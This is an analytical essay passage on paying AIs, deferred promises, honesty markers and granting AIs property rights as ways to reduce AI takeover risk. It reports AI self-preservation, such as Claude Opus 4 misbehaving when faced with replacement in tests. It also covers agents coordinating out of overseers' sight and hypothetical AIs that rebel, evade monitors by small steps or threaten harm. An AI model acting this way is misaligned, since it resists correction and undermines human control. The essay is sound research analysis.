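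Small bets wouldn't always show a developer how large a payment an AI would need. An AI with a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.000001 is almost indifferent between $1,000 for sure and an even chance of $2,001 or nothing, so it looks nearly risk-neutral at these stakes. Yet people could buy its cooperation for about $4 million, while a risk-neutral AI would want most of the universe.

### The generals and the wine

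Thornley and MacAskill accept that an AI could save its pay and use it to rebel. They first reply that an AI that receives nothing has nothing to lose by rebelling. They add that the sums are tiny. If the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year, $394 today is worth the same to it as a wage of about 10 cents a day. They expect AIs to be running companies and advising world leaders anyway, so this money would add little to their power. They compare the payments to expensive wine a dictator gives his generals. The generals already command troops, so the wine does little to help them stage a coup, but it may make them less inclined to try.

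The comparison works well for a single AI, which would earn less than $40 a year. But Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying every running copy of a model, because nobody knows whether one copy cares about money that goes to another. They also recommend paying tens, hundreds or thousands of times the minimum, in case developers have misjudged the AI's risk aversion or its trust in them. A million copies earning a hundred times the minimum would receive $10 million a day, or $3.65 billion a year. With a coefficient of 0.000001, each copy would need about $1,000 a day, and a million copies would cost $1 billion a day even without a safety margin. Thornley and MacAskill suggest running fewer copies of such a model if it turns out to be misaligned.

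Copies of an AI that share a goal have good reason to pool their money, but a single wage of 10 cents a day would have been enough for all of them. Copies have little reason to pool it if they don't care about each other's money. Developers can't tell which kind they have, so paying every copy is the safer way to remove the motive, but it also increases the risk that the copies will have the means, because they might pool their wages.

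Extra savings also increase an AI's power more than its willingness to cooperate. If its wealth grows from $394 to $39,400, its utility rises only from 0.98 to almost 1, but it can buy a hundred times as much computing power. A large safety margin is therefore useful mainly if the AI is less risk-averse than its developers think.

Thornley and MacAskill argue that risk aversion would make it almost impossible for an AI to grow rich by investing. This protection is weakest for the least risk-averse AIs, which are also the ones that need the largest payments. An AI with a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.01 would refuse to stake $100 at even money on a bet it had a 60% chance of winning, however rich it was. With a coefficient of 0.000001, it would stake $100,000 on the same bet.

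Developers could restrict what AIs buy and shut down any that spent money suspiciously. Neither measure helps much against an AI that is already almost certain it could take over. Thornley and MacAskill concede that payment would fail with such an AI. They hope to make deals with weaker ones first, including earlier versions of the same AI that are still in training and can't rule out that an apparent opportunity is a test.

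An AI that people can buy for $394 may also be cheap for someone else to buy. Thornley and MacAskill reply that a rival whom the AI trusts less than its developer can't outbid the developer, even with the whole universe. But the developer can't outbid a rival whom the AI trusts more. If the AI thought its developer had a 51% chance of paying and a rival had a 60% chance, the rival could beat any offer from the developer with about $190. One critic in an online discussion of the paper, *Risk Averse AIs*, thought hostile outsiders would have the advantage. A developer with a long record of paying would be in a better position than one that had often made fake offers to its models.

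### Promising half the future

If developers fail to make an AI risk-averse, they are back to offering large shares of the future, and it is hard to make such promises credible. Lukas Finnveden, whose work on deals with AIs Thornley and MacAskill cite, made some rough estimates in 2025. He started with a case where people and AIs each act as one group and both value each extra unit of resources as much as the last. The two sides then have nothing to gain from trade except avoiding risks that would destroy them both, because whatever one side gets, the other loses.

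Finnveden then considered a sincere offer of half of all future resources. There might be a 50% chance that people would keep such a promise, but the AI might put the chance at only 25% because it can't easily check what people tell it. The offer would be worth only 12.5% of all future resources to the AI, enough to prevent a takeover attempt with a 10% chance of success. People would still give up a quarter of all future resources on average, and Finnveden hesitated to recommend it. At this level of trust, no offer could deter a risk-neutral AI with more than a 25% chance of a successful takeover.

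The risk-averse AI in the main example would need a much smaller payment. If it had a 10% chance of taking over and thought it had a 25% chance of being paid, $51 would be enough. It would probably also think payment was more likely, since people lose little by keeping a promise of $51.

Finnveden was more hopeful about AIs that value every unit of resources equally but want different things. They would also find it hard to trust each other's promises, so a moderate effort by people might make cooperating with humans the better choice. Suppose twenty AIs together have a 10% chance of takeover and would divide the gains equally, so each can expect 0.5% of everything. If any one of them could stop the plot by reporting it, people would need to win over only one. Even if that AI saw a 25% chance of being paid, an offer of slightly more than 2% of everything would be enough. A united group would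 need more than 40% at the same odds.

Goldstein worries that a deal with one AI doesn't bind the others. That matters less here, because people need an informant, not an agreement with every AI. But they can't count on finding one. Rodriguez (2026) describes an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another organized themselves, and none of them told a human.

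Some AIs might want so little that a promise would hardly change their behavior. Finnveden expects that if a millionth of the universe would satisfy an AI, people grateful for its help would probably give it that much even without a promise. A strong promise might raise the AI's chance of getting it by about ten percentage points.

Finnveden also estimated how much the risk of AI takeover would fall if a leading AI company pledged 10% of its equity to pay AIs. In a world where AIs are secretly misaligned, the pledge might have a 15% chance of persuading an AI to cooperate. Finnveden halved this, partly because some AI might have cooperated without the pledge. Cooperation would lower the risk of takeover by about 17 percentage points, because the AI would help with safety work and its confession would serve as a warning. Multiplying these figures gives a reduction of about 1.3 percentage points.

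That result applies only if AIs are misaligned and hiding it, which Finnveden thought 20% likely. Reducing it further, to 55% of its value, allows for the chance that people would discover the problem by other means. The overall reduction in takeover risk is about 0.14 percentage points, from a total that Finnveden put at about 20%.

Finnveden warned against taking these numbers at face value. They also include only the pledge's effect on AIs' motives, not the power that AIs might gain from owning a tenth of a leading AI company. If that ownership raised the risk of takeover by more than 0.14 points, the pledge would do more harm than good.

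### When payment lowers the total risk

Let *a* be the chance that an AI attempts a takeover and *s* the chance that an attempt succeeds. The risk of takeover is *a* × *s*. If a payment changes these chances to *a*′ and *s*′, it lowers the risk when

*s*′/*s* < *a*/*a*′.

A payment that halves the chance that an AI tries to rebel is therefore worth making unless it more than doubles the chance that an attempt succeeds. In general, the payment has to reduce the chance of an attempt by a larger factor than it raises the chance of success.

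A developer can apply this condition without knowing whether its training has worked. Suppose there is a 20% chance that its AI is risk-averse. If the AI isn't, it will take the money and rebel anyway, so payment reduces the chance of an attempt from 100% to 80%. If an attempt would have had a 10% chance of success without the payment, paying lowers the risk as long as the chance of success with the payment stays below 12.5%. A few hundred dollars would almost certainly keep it below that, but billions of dollars in pooled wages might not.

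The calculation is harder if payment only delays a takeover attempt. Critics raised this objection in the online discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*. One suggested that developers might prefer AIs that rebel early, when they are very likely to fail, because a failed attempt would be a clear warning and could lower the risk from later AIs. A co-author replied that an AI would probably attempt a takeover only if it had more than about a 1% chance of success, which is a large risk to accept for a warning. The co-author suggested instead giving a risk-averse AI some money and seeing what it bought. The critic still thought a failed takeover would convince more people, but on balance preferred risk-averse AIs to risk-neutral ones.

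Suppose an unpaid AI would rebel now with a 10% chance of success, and a failed attempt would lead people to fix the problem for good. If payment delays any rebellion until the AI would have a 60% chance of success, paying lowers the total risk only if the chance of a later attempt is below one in six. People would have to use the delay to make an attempt that unlikely, perhaps with safety research they had paid the AI to do.

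## Choosing the form and timing of payment to an AI

A developer that has decided how much to pay an AI still has to choose what to pay with and when. Two payments that the AI values equally can add very different amounts to its power, just as a state can strengthen a rival much more by giving up a line of border forts than by giving up an equally valued farming province.

In 2026, Alexa Pan, who studies deals with AIs at Redwood Research, proposed sorting payments along two axes. Freedom is how freely the AI can choose what to spend the payment on. Influence is how much lasting power the AI can expect to gain from it. The placements below are rough.

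| Payment | Freedom | Influence | AIs that would want it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, meaning a high score that the developer records | Low | Low | Those that care about their scores |
| Preserved weights, the stored numbers that make up a trained model | Low | Low unless someone runs the model again | Those that care about their own survival |
| Computing time in a sealed environment | Medium | Low | Those with a project of their own |
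| Money for approved purchases | Medium | Rises with the sum | Most |
| Money or computing power without conditions | High | High | Nearly all |
| A share of future resources | High once paid | High, but only later | Those with long-term goals |

Few payments give an AI a lot of freedom but little influence. Pan points out that there are many ways to turn resources into lasting influence, so an AI that can buy anything can buy power too. A developer that wants to let an AI spend freely therefore has to keep the sum small or monitor how the AI spends it.

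### Restricting what the AI can buy

Most proposals have someone review the AI's purchases. In *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover*, Davidson would reward an AI that confesses with computing time in a secure environment or a donation to a cause it cares about, but not with resources it controls freely. The reviewer has to be able to recognize dangerous requests, because an AI might ask for a scientific simulation that looks harmless and use the result to plan a takeover.

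Review also makes the payment worth less to the AI. Take the risk-averse AI that would cooperate for $394, but suppose it sees a 90% chance of being paid and has a 50% chance of taking over. If it can spend the money freely, $81 is enough. If it expects a reviewer to approve what it wants only 80% of the time, its chance of a useful payment falls to 72% and it needs $119. If it expects approval only 55% of the time, that chance falls just below 50% and no sum is enough. A developer can reduce this loss of value by publishing in advance what it would approve.

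The safest payments give an AI no power, but they work only if the AI wants them. An AI that cares about its recorded score, for example, might cooperate in exchange for a higher one, which would cost almost nothing to provide. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley and MacAskill consider training AIs to value such points, but advise against relying on them. An AI might learn to care about points and still care about paperclips, and it could then have as much reason as before to seize resources for making paperclips.

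If a developer can satisfy an AI using very few resources, it may be wrong to withhold what the AI wants until it helps. But a developer that provides it unconditionally has nothing left to bargain with.

### Lump sums, wages and prices

Thornley and MacAskill suggest matching the payment schedule to the task. An AI would get a prompt lump sum for a single act, such as revealing misalignment, and a wage for continuing work. It would get a lump sum years later for work that nobody can yet judge, such as research on how to align later AIs.

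A wage gives the AI something to lose, just as installments restrained the attacker in Schwarz and Sonin's model. With a discount factor of 0.9, an AI that earns 1 a round always has future pay worth 9 to lose. But if it saves everything, it holds 9 after nine rounds and 50 after fifty, while the future pay it would lose by rebelling is still worth only 9. If someone else holds the savings, the AI stands to lose those as well and can't spend them on a rebellion, but it has to trust whoever holds them.

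Finnveden considers paying for labor the worst option. He expects most of the benefit to come from a few pieces of information, above all whether a model is misaligned. Even when developers want honest work, a small number of good examples might be enough to train other systems to imitate it.

That information is hard to price because AIs with different goals would need different amounts. Finnveden suggests promising each AI enough that it won't regret having helped, but notes that this would pay an AI willing to destroy humanity more than one reluctant to harm people. Suppose the reluctant AI would confess for $10 and the ruthless one for $400. If the developer pays whatever each claims to need, both will ask for $400. An AI might also have a reason to make its own goals more aggressive. A fixed price of $400 removes the incentive to lie, but the developer then pays the reluctant AI $390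 more than it needed.

A fixed price can also encourage the behavior it is meant to uncover. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* gives the example of a $5,000 payment for each piece of evidence of past scheming, which an AI could earn by scheming and saving the evidence. Paying only for acts that came before the offer would help, unless the AI expected the developer to repeat the offer. Developers can't simply train models to confess either, because, as Davidson notes, rewarding confessions during training would push every model, even an aligned one, to call itself misaligned.

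### Paying after the danger has passed

Large payments are safest once AIs can no longer use them to take control. Davidson would pay after people have solved alignment and become rich enough to easily check which AIs helped and reward them generously. Redwood Research would keep most of the money in escrow until civilization is stable. By then, researchers might be able to tell whether an AI had sabotaged its work or held back useful ideas, as long as the company had kept the right records.

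A deferred payment also gives the AI a stake in people remaining in control, because it gets nothing from them if they lose. Davidson worked out when this is enough to win its cooperation. Let *u* be the value of the payment to the AI as a fraction of what an AI takeover would be worth to it. Let *h* be the chance that people stay in control even if this AI works against them, and *m* the amount by which its opposition lowers their chance. The AI cooperates if

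*uh* > (1 − *u*)*m*.

If *h* is 70% and the AI can lower people's chance by only two percentage points, a guaranteed payment has to be worth about 3% as much to it as a takeover. If the AI thinks there is only a 10% chance that people will pay, the payment has to be worth 28% as much. But if another AI can lower people's chance by 30 points, from 80% to 50%, a guaranteed payment would have to be worth 37.5% as much as a takeover, and at a 10% chance of payment, nothing people could offer would be enough. Deferring payment therefore works much better with early, weak AIs than with strong ones.

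The payment falls due after the AI has lost its leverage. Suppose people and an AI divide a prize worth 1 today and 1 tomorrow, and each side loses 0.1 if they fight. The AI has a 20% chance of winning today and no chance tomorrow. Fighting today would be worth 0.2 × 2 − 0.1, or 0.3, to the AI. People can safely give it only 0.05 today, because anything more would help it take control.

A payment of 0.25 tomorrow would make up the difference. It would leave people with 1.7, more than the 1.5 they expect from a fight, so they have good reason to promise it. But by tomorrow the AI won't be able to win a fight, and people will gain 0.25 by keeping the money. If the AI expects this, it attacks today.

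Deferring payment creates the same commitment problem as in the earlier two-period test, except that people are now the side gaining power. The AI is in the same position as the poor in Acemoglu and Robinson's account of the franchise. The rich solved that problem by giving the poor power, but deferred payment is designed to avoid giving the AI power. Paying the AI sooner brings back the original problem, because people then have to trust it not to use the money against them.

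The AI may need only partial trust in people's promises. In the example, people would rather pay up to 0.45 tomorrow than fight today, so a risk-neutral AI has to believe there is at least a 56% chance that they will keep a promise to pay that much.

Long delays make that harder. The risk-averse AI would accept $81 at once, but if each year of waiting cuts its chance of being paid by a tenth and it discounts later money at 10% a year, it would need about $455 after a five-year delay. With a six-year delay, its chance of being paid falls below its 50% chance of taking over, and no sum is enough. This limit exists because waiting makes the AI doubt that it will be paid. If waiting didn't affect its trust, it would need only about $131 after five years.

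Davidson gives reasons why people might pay anyway. The wait may be only a few decades, so many of those who made the promise would still be alive. The payment would be tiny compared with the wealth of that time, and most people have limited use for more resources. But Davidson accepts that the winners may not want to spend anything on paperclips. A small group might also have seized power and not feel bound by others' promises.

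### Making the promise harder to break

The simplest remedy is for developers to build a record of keeping their promises. Thornley and MacAskill want developers to start paying AIs now, both in training and in ordinary use, so that later models can see that people have paid. This works best for small payments, because a developer that planned to break one very large promise would still have good reason to keep many small ones first, much as a rival with unlimited aims may avoid confrontation while it grows stronger.

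Suppose an AI initially thinks a developer is equally likely to be reliable or opportunistic. If an opportunist would keep each small promise 90% of the time, ten kept promises raise the chance that the developer is reliable to 74%. If an opportunist would keep all of them, the chance stays at 50%.

A developer can also give the money to someone with less reason to keep it. Redwood Research proposes a foundation whose trustees would represent the interests of AIs that have made deals. The developer would donate money earmarked for a particular AI, which would decide with the trustees how to use it. They might buy computing time for the AI to think about its values, donate to a cause it cares about, or invest the money for later. The AI would then have to rely more on the foundation than on the company.

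Having trustees hold an AI's payment shifts the commitment problem to the trustees. An AI is not a legal person, so it can't sue trustees who neglect it, and courts have little experience of holding trustees to a machine's wishes. Redwood Research would therefore both bind the trustees legally and choose ones who care about the mission. A government could still seize the money from honest trustees. Pan thinks people would be slower to defend an AI's property than one another's, partly because they wouldn't expect their own to be next.

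Another scheme uses people who can already go to court. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, a 2025 post, proposes that a company sign separate contracts with several people the AI trusts. Each person would publicly recommend that AIs work for the company, and the company would owe that person a payment if the AIs did so safely. Each would also promise the AI in person to spend the money as the AI wished. If the company refused to pay, they could sue and spend the settlement the same way. The post credits the core idea to a discussion with the law professor Gabriel Weil.

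The courts would enforce an ordinary contract between humans, so the AI wouldn't need a judge to rule in favor of a machine. But nothing would enforce the last step, in which each person spends the money for the AI. The post suggests spreading the promises over many people, preferably in several countries. Its author had come to think that most of the credibility would come from particular people's habit of keeping promises, and less from the legal mechanism.

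The same people might have to decide when it was safe to pay. One reader of the proposal thought that only a few of the suggested people could do that job well, and that 2029 was much too early for any large payment. Another objected to the whole approach because an AI would gain a new way to manipulate society if prominent researchers felt indebted to it. The author agreed that large payments should wait until people were very secure, but was happy to make small donations at an AI's request to set a precedent.

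Giving AIs the right to own property and make contracts would let them enforce deals themselves. It would also change their power far more than a trust or a personal promise would.

### What an AI could check

These safeguards work only if the AI can tell that they exist. A developer that controls what its models see could invent a foundation, a contract or a history of payments. Researchers also routinely lie to models to test them, so an AI that receives a generous offer in return for confessing may reasonably suspect another test.

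Finnveden observes that promises of small payments are easier to believe. If it would cost $100,000 to fake convincing emails and recordings about a $4,000 donation, the developer might as well make the donation. But faking the evidence for a $10 billion promise would cost far less than paying. So the large deferred payments that might win over an ambitious AI are the hardest to promise credibly.

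The way a company uses an AI also affects how well the AI can check an offer. An AI that receives only short, edited messages can't check much. It is harder to fake what an AI sees if it browses the internet and holds video calls, according to a reply to readers of the proposal about personal promises. Developers could make their offers more believable by giving AIs wider access, but those AIs would be harder to monitor, and developers would lose some of the control that keeps them weak.

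Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* proposes using a pair of markers to solve part of this problem. The company would promise not to lie deliberately in any statement placed between the markers, and would train its models to recognize them. Only a few administrators could use the markers, software would filter them out of users' messages, and a compliance officer would review every use and report each quarter. Outside the markers, the company would promise not to make false offers of cooperation to models that didn't know the policy.

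The draft makes an exception for training text, which could contain false statements between the markers so that models could read honest discussions of how people use or abuse the markers. The company could also test some models with false statements there, after teaching those models not to trust the markers.

The main drawback of an honesty policy is that it interferes with safety testing. Researchers learn how models behave by putting them in invented situations, including some in which a model believes that a reckless company built it. A model that always remembered the policy would often see through these tests. But a company that kept making fake offers would teach its models to doubt real ones. Forethought leaves much of this conflict unresolved, including whether the company could plant beliefs in a model by means other than text.

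A model also has to believe that the policy is real. Forethought hopes that a long public discussion would be hard to fake, and suggests that the company could sign a contract to pay penalties for violations. In *Being honest with AIs*, Finnveden adds that moral feeling gives people another reason to keep their word and could lead supporters of AI rights to back such a policy. The draft promises much less on compensation. The company would state an intention to compensate AIs for harms they suffer by helping, but only if this didn't significantly harm its other interests.

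### What developers have promised and paid

Anthropic has made the clearest public promises, and they take little power away from the company. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, it committed to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It gave safety as one reason, because in fictional tests Claude Opus 4 had resorted to misaligned behavior when it faced replacement and had no other way to prevent it. *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* reports seeing no other AI company go as far at the time. The Decoder reported that Anthropic repeated the pledge in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026.

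Anthropic also promised to interview models before retiring them and record their preferences, but it did not commit to acting on them. It has acted on a few. For example, after Claude Sonnet 3.6 asked for more support for users attached to retiring models, the company published a page of guidance.

Anthropic did more for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company kept the model available to paying users and gave it a newsletter to publish weekly essays for at least three months. Staff review each essay before posting it but set a high bar for vetoing one. On Pan's axes, this payment gives the model some freedom and, because people read the essays, a little influence. Anthropic did not promise to do the same for other models.

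Preserving weights appeals only to some AIs, since a model that wants to finish a task gains nothing from sitting in storage. *Model weight preservation* calls Anthropic's pledge to preserve weights a good precedent but doubts that it benefits models directly. *On model weight preservation* imagines a model so dangerous that Anthropic has to shut it down at once, and keeping its weights would risk theft or escape. Anthropic might then have to break its pledge, which would damage the trust the pledge was meant to build. Forethought recommends storing weights so that a company can delete them quickly if a takeover is imminent, and a developer could write that exception into its promise from the start.

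Cash payments have been small. In an experiment published in January 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it disliked and, in some versions, offered up to $4,000 for causes of its choice. Transformer reports that Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, but that offering money changed its behavior no more than letting it take its objection to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. The experimenters paid $2,000 to a center for research on safe AI and $1,500 to a fund for animal charities, according to the account quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Strange, Strange World of Alignment Training*.

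In *Making deals with AIs*, researchers promised Google's Gemini models a bounty for reporting their own misalignment, and the models reported minor forms of it. Gemini 2.0 Flash asked for computing resources to test itself for bias, and Gemini 2.5 Pro asked for a donation to alignment research. The researchers ran the tests and made the donation. These payments add to the record of promises kept, but they were all small and due soon afterward, so they are weak evidence of whether people would honor a large promise decades later.

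In October 2026 Anthropic also banned users from treating Claude cruelly (The Express Tribune, *Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour against its Claude AI*). The ban doesn't increase Claude's power. It also gives Claude no new reason to cooperate, since Claude doesn't have to do anything to earn the protection.

Other people in the industry reject the idea that an AI has interests that a payment could serve. Mustafa Suleyman, a senior AI executive at Microsoft, argues in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026) that AIs have no innate preferences and that training them to believe they may deserve rights will make them harder to control. His view matters for deferred payments even if he is right about today's models. Redwood Research warns that promises to AIs become less credible if a politically important group dismisses AI welfare. An AI deciding whether to wait for payment would have to guess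 which view will prevail when payment is due.

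## Granting AIs property and contract rights

An AI with the right to own property and sign contracts could earn and invest money, so its power could keep growing long after it received those rights. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that governments should protect people by granting these rights even to misaligned AIs. Salib is a law professor, and Goldstein is the philosopher who applied the bargaining theory of war to AI.

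### The game under present law

Under current law, a company owns the AIs it builds and may delete or retrain them. It has a strong incentive to do so when an AI's goals only partly match its own, since an AI whose goals overlap 80% with the company's is worth far more to it than one whose goals overlap 40%. An AI that foresees this has reason to attack first, and it may attack anyone likely to side with the company, so other people share the risk of a shutdown while the company gets all the benefit.

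Salib and Goldstein treat people and AIs as two players, each of which can attack the other or leave it alone. Shutting down or retraining an AI counts as an attack. The numbers are illustrative, and each cell gives the AI's payoff first.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

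If people leave the AI alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. If people attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. Attacking is better for it either way, and people face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and each get 1,000 instead of 3,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Legal penalties don't deter an AI that already expects its owner to delete it, because they can't make it any worse off.

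### A right against shutdown

One remedy would be to forbid companies from deleting or reprogramming an AI without good reason, though they could still make it work for them full time. In this version of the game, people either exploit the AI or leave it alone, and the AI either attacks or obeys.

| | People exploit the AI | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
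| AI obeys | 1,500 / 3,500 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

The right transfers 1,500 from people to an AI that obeys. An exploited AI now does better by obeying than by attacking, and people do better by exploiting it than by leaving it alone, so there is no war. But if people stopped exploiting the AI, it would gain by attacking them.

The peace is also fragile. The AI obeys only if the right gives it more than the 1,000 it would get from a fight, and people go on exploiting it only if they keep more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. Both conditions can hold only if a one-sided attack is worth more than 4,000. Salib and Goldstein show that if the attack is worth 3,999, no version of the right keeps the peace, although the original game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

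Even at 5,000, the AI has to believe the right will last. People lose whatever the AI gains from the right, so they will be tempted to repeal it later. If they expect the AI to grow stronger, they also have a reason to attack while they still can. A law does little to solve this commitment problem if the people who passed it can repeal it.

### How trade changes the game

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue over harm done to them. Corporations already have all three. A contract in which people and AIs promised not to attack each other would be worthless, since a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce small exchanges. An AI might design a vaccine, for example, in return for computing time to use as it liked. Both sides gain because each values what it receives more than what it gives up.

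In their example, each exchange is worth 3 to each side. The two sides can keep trading indefinitely unless one attacks, which ends trade for good. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could get from a one-sided attack.

| | People attack | People keep trading |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI keeps trading | 0 / 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

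Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, because neither side wants to keep trading while the other attacks it. But mutual trade is now an equilibrium too, and the outcome depends on what each side expects of the other. Salib and Goldstein therefore favor granting rights early, as soon as AIs can benefit from using them. AIs would then be weak enough for people to exploit, so trading with them instead would be a believable sign of good faith, because people would be giving up what they could gain by exploiting them.

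The figure of 1,667 ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would generally just mean more exchanges, but if δ is 0.99 from one exchange to the next, even an endless series is worth only 300. Trade beats a one-sided attack only when δ is above 0.9994. Frequent exchanges make this condition easier to meet. For an AI that discounts the future by 10% a year, 176 exchanges a year would be enough. With that discounting, a year of trade has to be worth a little over a tenth of a successful attack.

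A more serious problem is that the payoff from attacking never grows in the model. An attacker ends up with 5,000 in total, however long the two sides have traded and however rich the victim has become. A real attacker could keep its own earnings and take the victim's as well. In a shorter version of the game, three exchanges bring each side 12 and a one-sided attack brings 10. If an attacker could keep the 8 it had earned from two exchanges and then gain 10 by attacking, it would have 18, so it would attack instead of making the third exchange. Trade therefore prevents an attack only if, at every point, future trade is worth more than whatever an attacker could seize.

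### What people would have to sell

At first people would have plenty to sell, because they own nearly all the computers, land and power plants. Once AIs had bought what they wanted, people would have little left to offer except their labor. Salib and Goldstein think human labor could stay valuable even if AIs were better at every task. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her taxes in half an hour is still better off paying an accountant $300, because she could earn $500 in that time. Similarly, an AI might hire people to maintain its servers so it could use its computing time for something more valuable.

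An AI can copy itself, so it is less likely to be short of time than of chips or energy. An AI short of chips could gain by hiring people, since they don't need advanced chips to live. But people do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would do better to seize the power supply and let people starve. The case for lasting peace depends partly on which resource is scarce, which could change whenever someone builds a new chip factory or power plant.

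They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomized trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But no group in these studies could replace its trading partners with copies of itself, as AIs might.

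### When rights would raise the risk

Salib and Goldstein sort AIs by power. People can reliably control a low-power AI, whatever its goals. A high-power AI could defeat people while losing almost nothing, and would gain nothing by trading with them. Rights make little difference in either case. They matter for a moderate-power AI, which might win or lose a conflict and has something to gain from trade.

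In this account, rights raise the risk only if the AI has moderate power when it receives them, can use them to become much more powerful, and gains enough to become a high-power AI. People might have defeated the original AI and learned not to build another, but they would have no chance against it once it had become richer.

Salib and Goldstein still expect rights to lower the overall risk. They argue that a moderate-power AI without rights is practically certain to attack, so granting rights can't make conflict more likely and at worst delays it.

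That certainty comes from modeling the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games are possible and chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape. A real AI might choose not to attack if it disliked risk, had only a minor conflict with people or expected to lose. For example, the early schemer in Redwood Research's story never attempts a takeover.

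Suppose rights would double an AI's chance of winning if it attacked, from 30% to 60%. If the AI were certain to attack without rights, the risk of takeover would be 30%, and granting rights would lower that risk as long as it brought the chance of an attack below 50%. If the chance of an attack without rights were only 20%, the risk would be 6%, and rights would have to bring the chance of an attack below 10% to reduce it. Rights might instead make an attack more likely, because an AI that wouldn't attack with a 30% chance of winning might do so with a 60% chance. If the chance of an attack rose from 20% to 30%, the risk of takeover would triple to 18%. The third condition is therefore too narrow, because it would not cover this AI, which would still have a 40% chance of losing and so would not have become a high-power AI.

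Salib and Goldstein might answer that an AI with so little inclination to attack has low power. But a low-power AI could use its wages to become more dangerous. They doubt this would happen often, because an AI that needed only a little more money to threaten people could probably get it without rights, by escaping or by persuading someone to help. That is plausible for an AI that is already close to escaping, but a closely monitored one might have no such opportunity until it had a bank account.

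### Duties and penalties

Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to AIs' rights to keep AIs from becoming highly powerful. AIs could not buy weapons or political influence, or improve their own abilities without human oversight. Governments might also stop them from improving at tasks that people still do better. AIs would have to keep records of how they used computing power, cooperate with monitors and hand over copies of their weights. They would have no general right to privacy, because they could use it to hide new abilities, and no right to reproduce, because they could copy themselves until they far outnumbered people.

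An AI that owns property has something to lose, so fines can deter it. Salib and Goldstein would base the fines on how much a violation helps an AI escape control, since an AI that buys weapons may not have harmed anyone yet. If a violation is worth 10 to an AI and regulators catch one in five violations, the fine has to be more than 50. If the AI owns only 40, no fine it can pay is large enough, and regulators would also have to threaten to take away its right to trade.

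They also want people to be better able to hurt an AI that attacks. An off-switch could help even if it didn't always work. If a successful attack is worth 5,000 to an AI, a failed attack is worth nothing, and continued trade is worth 4,000, a switch with more than a one-in-five chance of working would deter the attack. Another option is a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which would harm AIs far more than people.

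These arrangements work only while people are strong enough to enforce them. Salib and Goldstein reject a contract not to attack because the winner could destroy the courts that would enforce it, and a duty not to gain power has a similar weakness. Regulators can punish early violations while an AI is still weak, but if they miss enough of them, the AI may become powerful enough to ignore the fines. An AI could also use salami tactics, breaking the rules in steps so small that punishing them doesn't seem worth losing a valuable trading partner. Harsh fines for small violations are meant to prevent this, but businesses that relied on the AI's work would press regulators to be lenient.

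Salib and Goldstein think granting AIs rights early is fairly safe because people would readily override the rights after a serious attack. But the easier it is to take rights away, the less they reassure an AI. The vote was a stronger commitment in the nineteenth century because the poor could use it to defend what they had gained. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on political rights for AIs, but they point out that foreign companies hold property securely without a vote, since a government that taxed them too heavily would lose the benefits of trading with them.

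### Getting rich by small steps

An AI that buys a little more each year is like the side in Fearon's model that gains territory a little at a time. Suppose people start with 99 units of wealth and AIs with 1, and that human wealth grows by 5% a year and AI wealth by 30%.

| Year | Human wealth | AI wealth | AIs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 161 | 14 | 8% |
| 20 | 263 | 190 | 42% |
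| 30 | 428 | 2,620 | 86% |

People get richer every year even as they lose power, so they never have an obvious moment to object. Their growing wealth gives them even more reason to accept the shift than the side making concessions has in Fearon's model.

But the declining side in Fearon's model is a single actor that weighs each concession against a war. Someone who sells computing time to an AI receives the full price and bears only a tiny part of the resulting shift in power. A government might refuse to sell the chip factory that would let AIs do without human suppliers, as a state might refuse to give up its bank of the river, but a private owner with a good offer has little reason to refuse.

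Fearon's model also gives a reason to grant AIs property rights. A side is most likely to fight when its power exceeds its share of resources. An AI that owns nothing has no share, so it has more to gain from fighting as it becomes more capable. If its property grows along with its power, the gap between its power and its share may stay small. But the gap widens if each increase in wealth adds even more to the AI's power, as it would under offense dominance.

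### Wider freedoms

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, expects the first AIs with goals of their own to be too weak to take over. They would try to escape or to persuade people to give them more freedom. If people responded only with tighter control, the AIs would get better at deceiving them, and people would have to get better at detecting it. With legal freedom, an AI could admit what it wanted and pursue it openly. An AI with roughly human abilities that wanted paperclips would do better to earn money and buy them than to steal them and risk deactivation. Barnett would still keep some controls. He thinks people would lose little by granting these freedoms if AIs turned out to be aligned, because the AIs could give their income to people.

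One critic replied that an AI will look for ways around whatever rules remain. Suppose it would double its wealth if the people mismanaging their side of a contract died. It could secretly release a pandemic, with a 40% chance of being caught and losing everything it owned, and still end up with 1.2 times its present wealth on average. Bargaining doesn't solve the problem, because the AI would have to reveal its threat, and paying it off would invite the next one. The critic added that most people never consider such plans because they care what others think of them, and that laws that work when one person in a hundred lacks this concern may fail when almost every AI lacks it.

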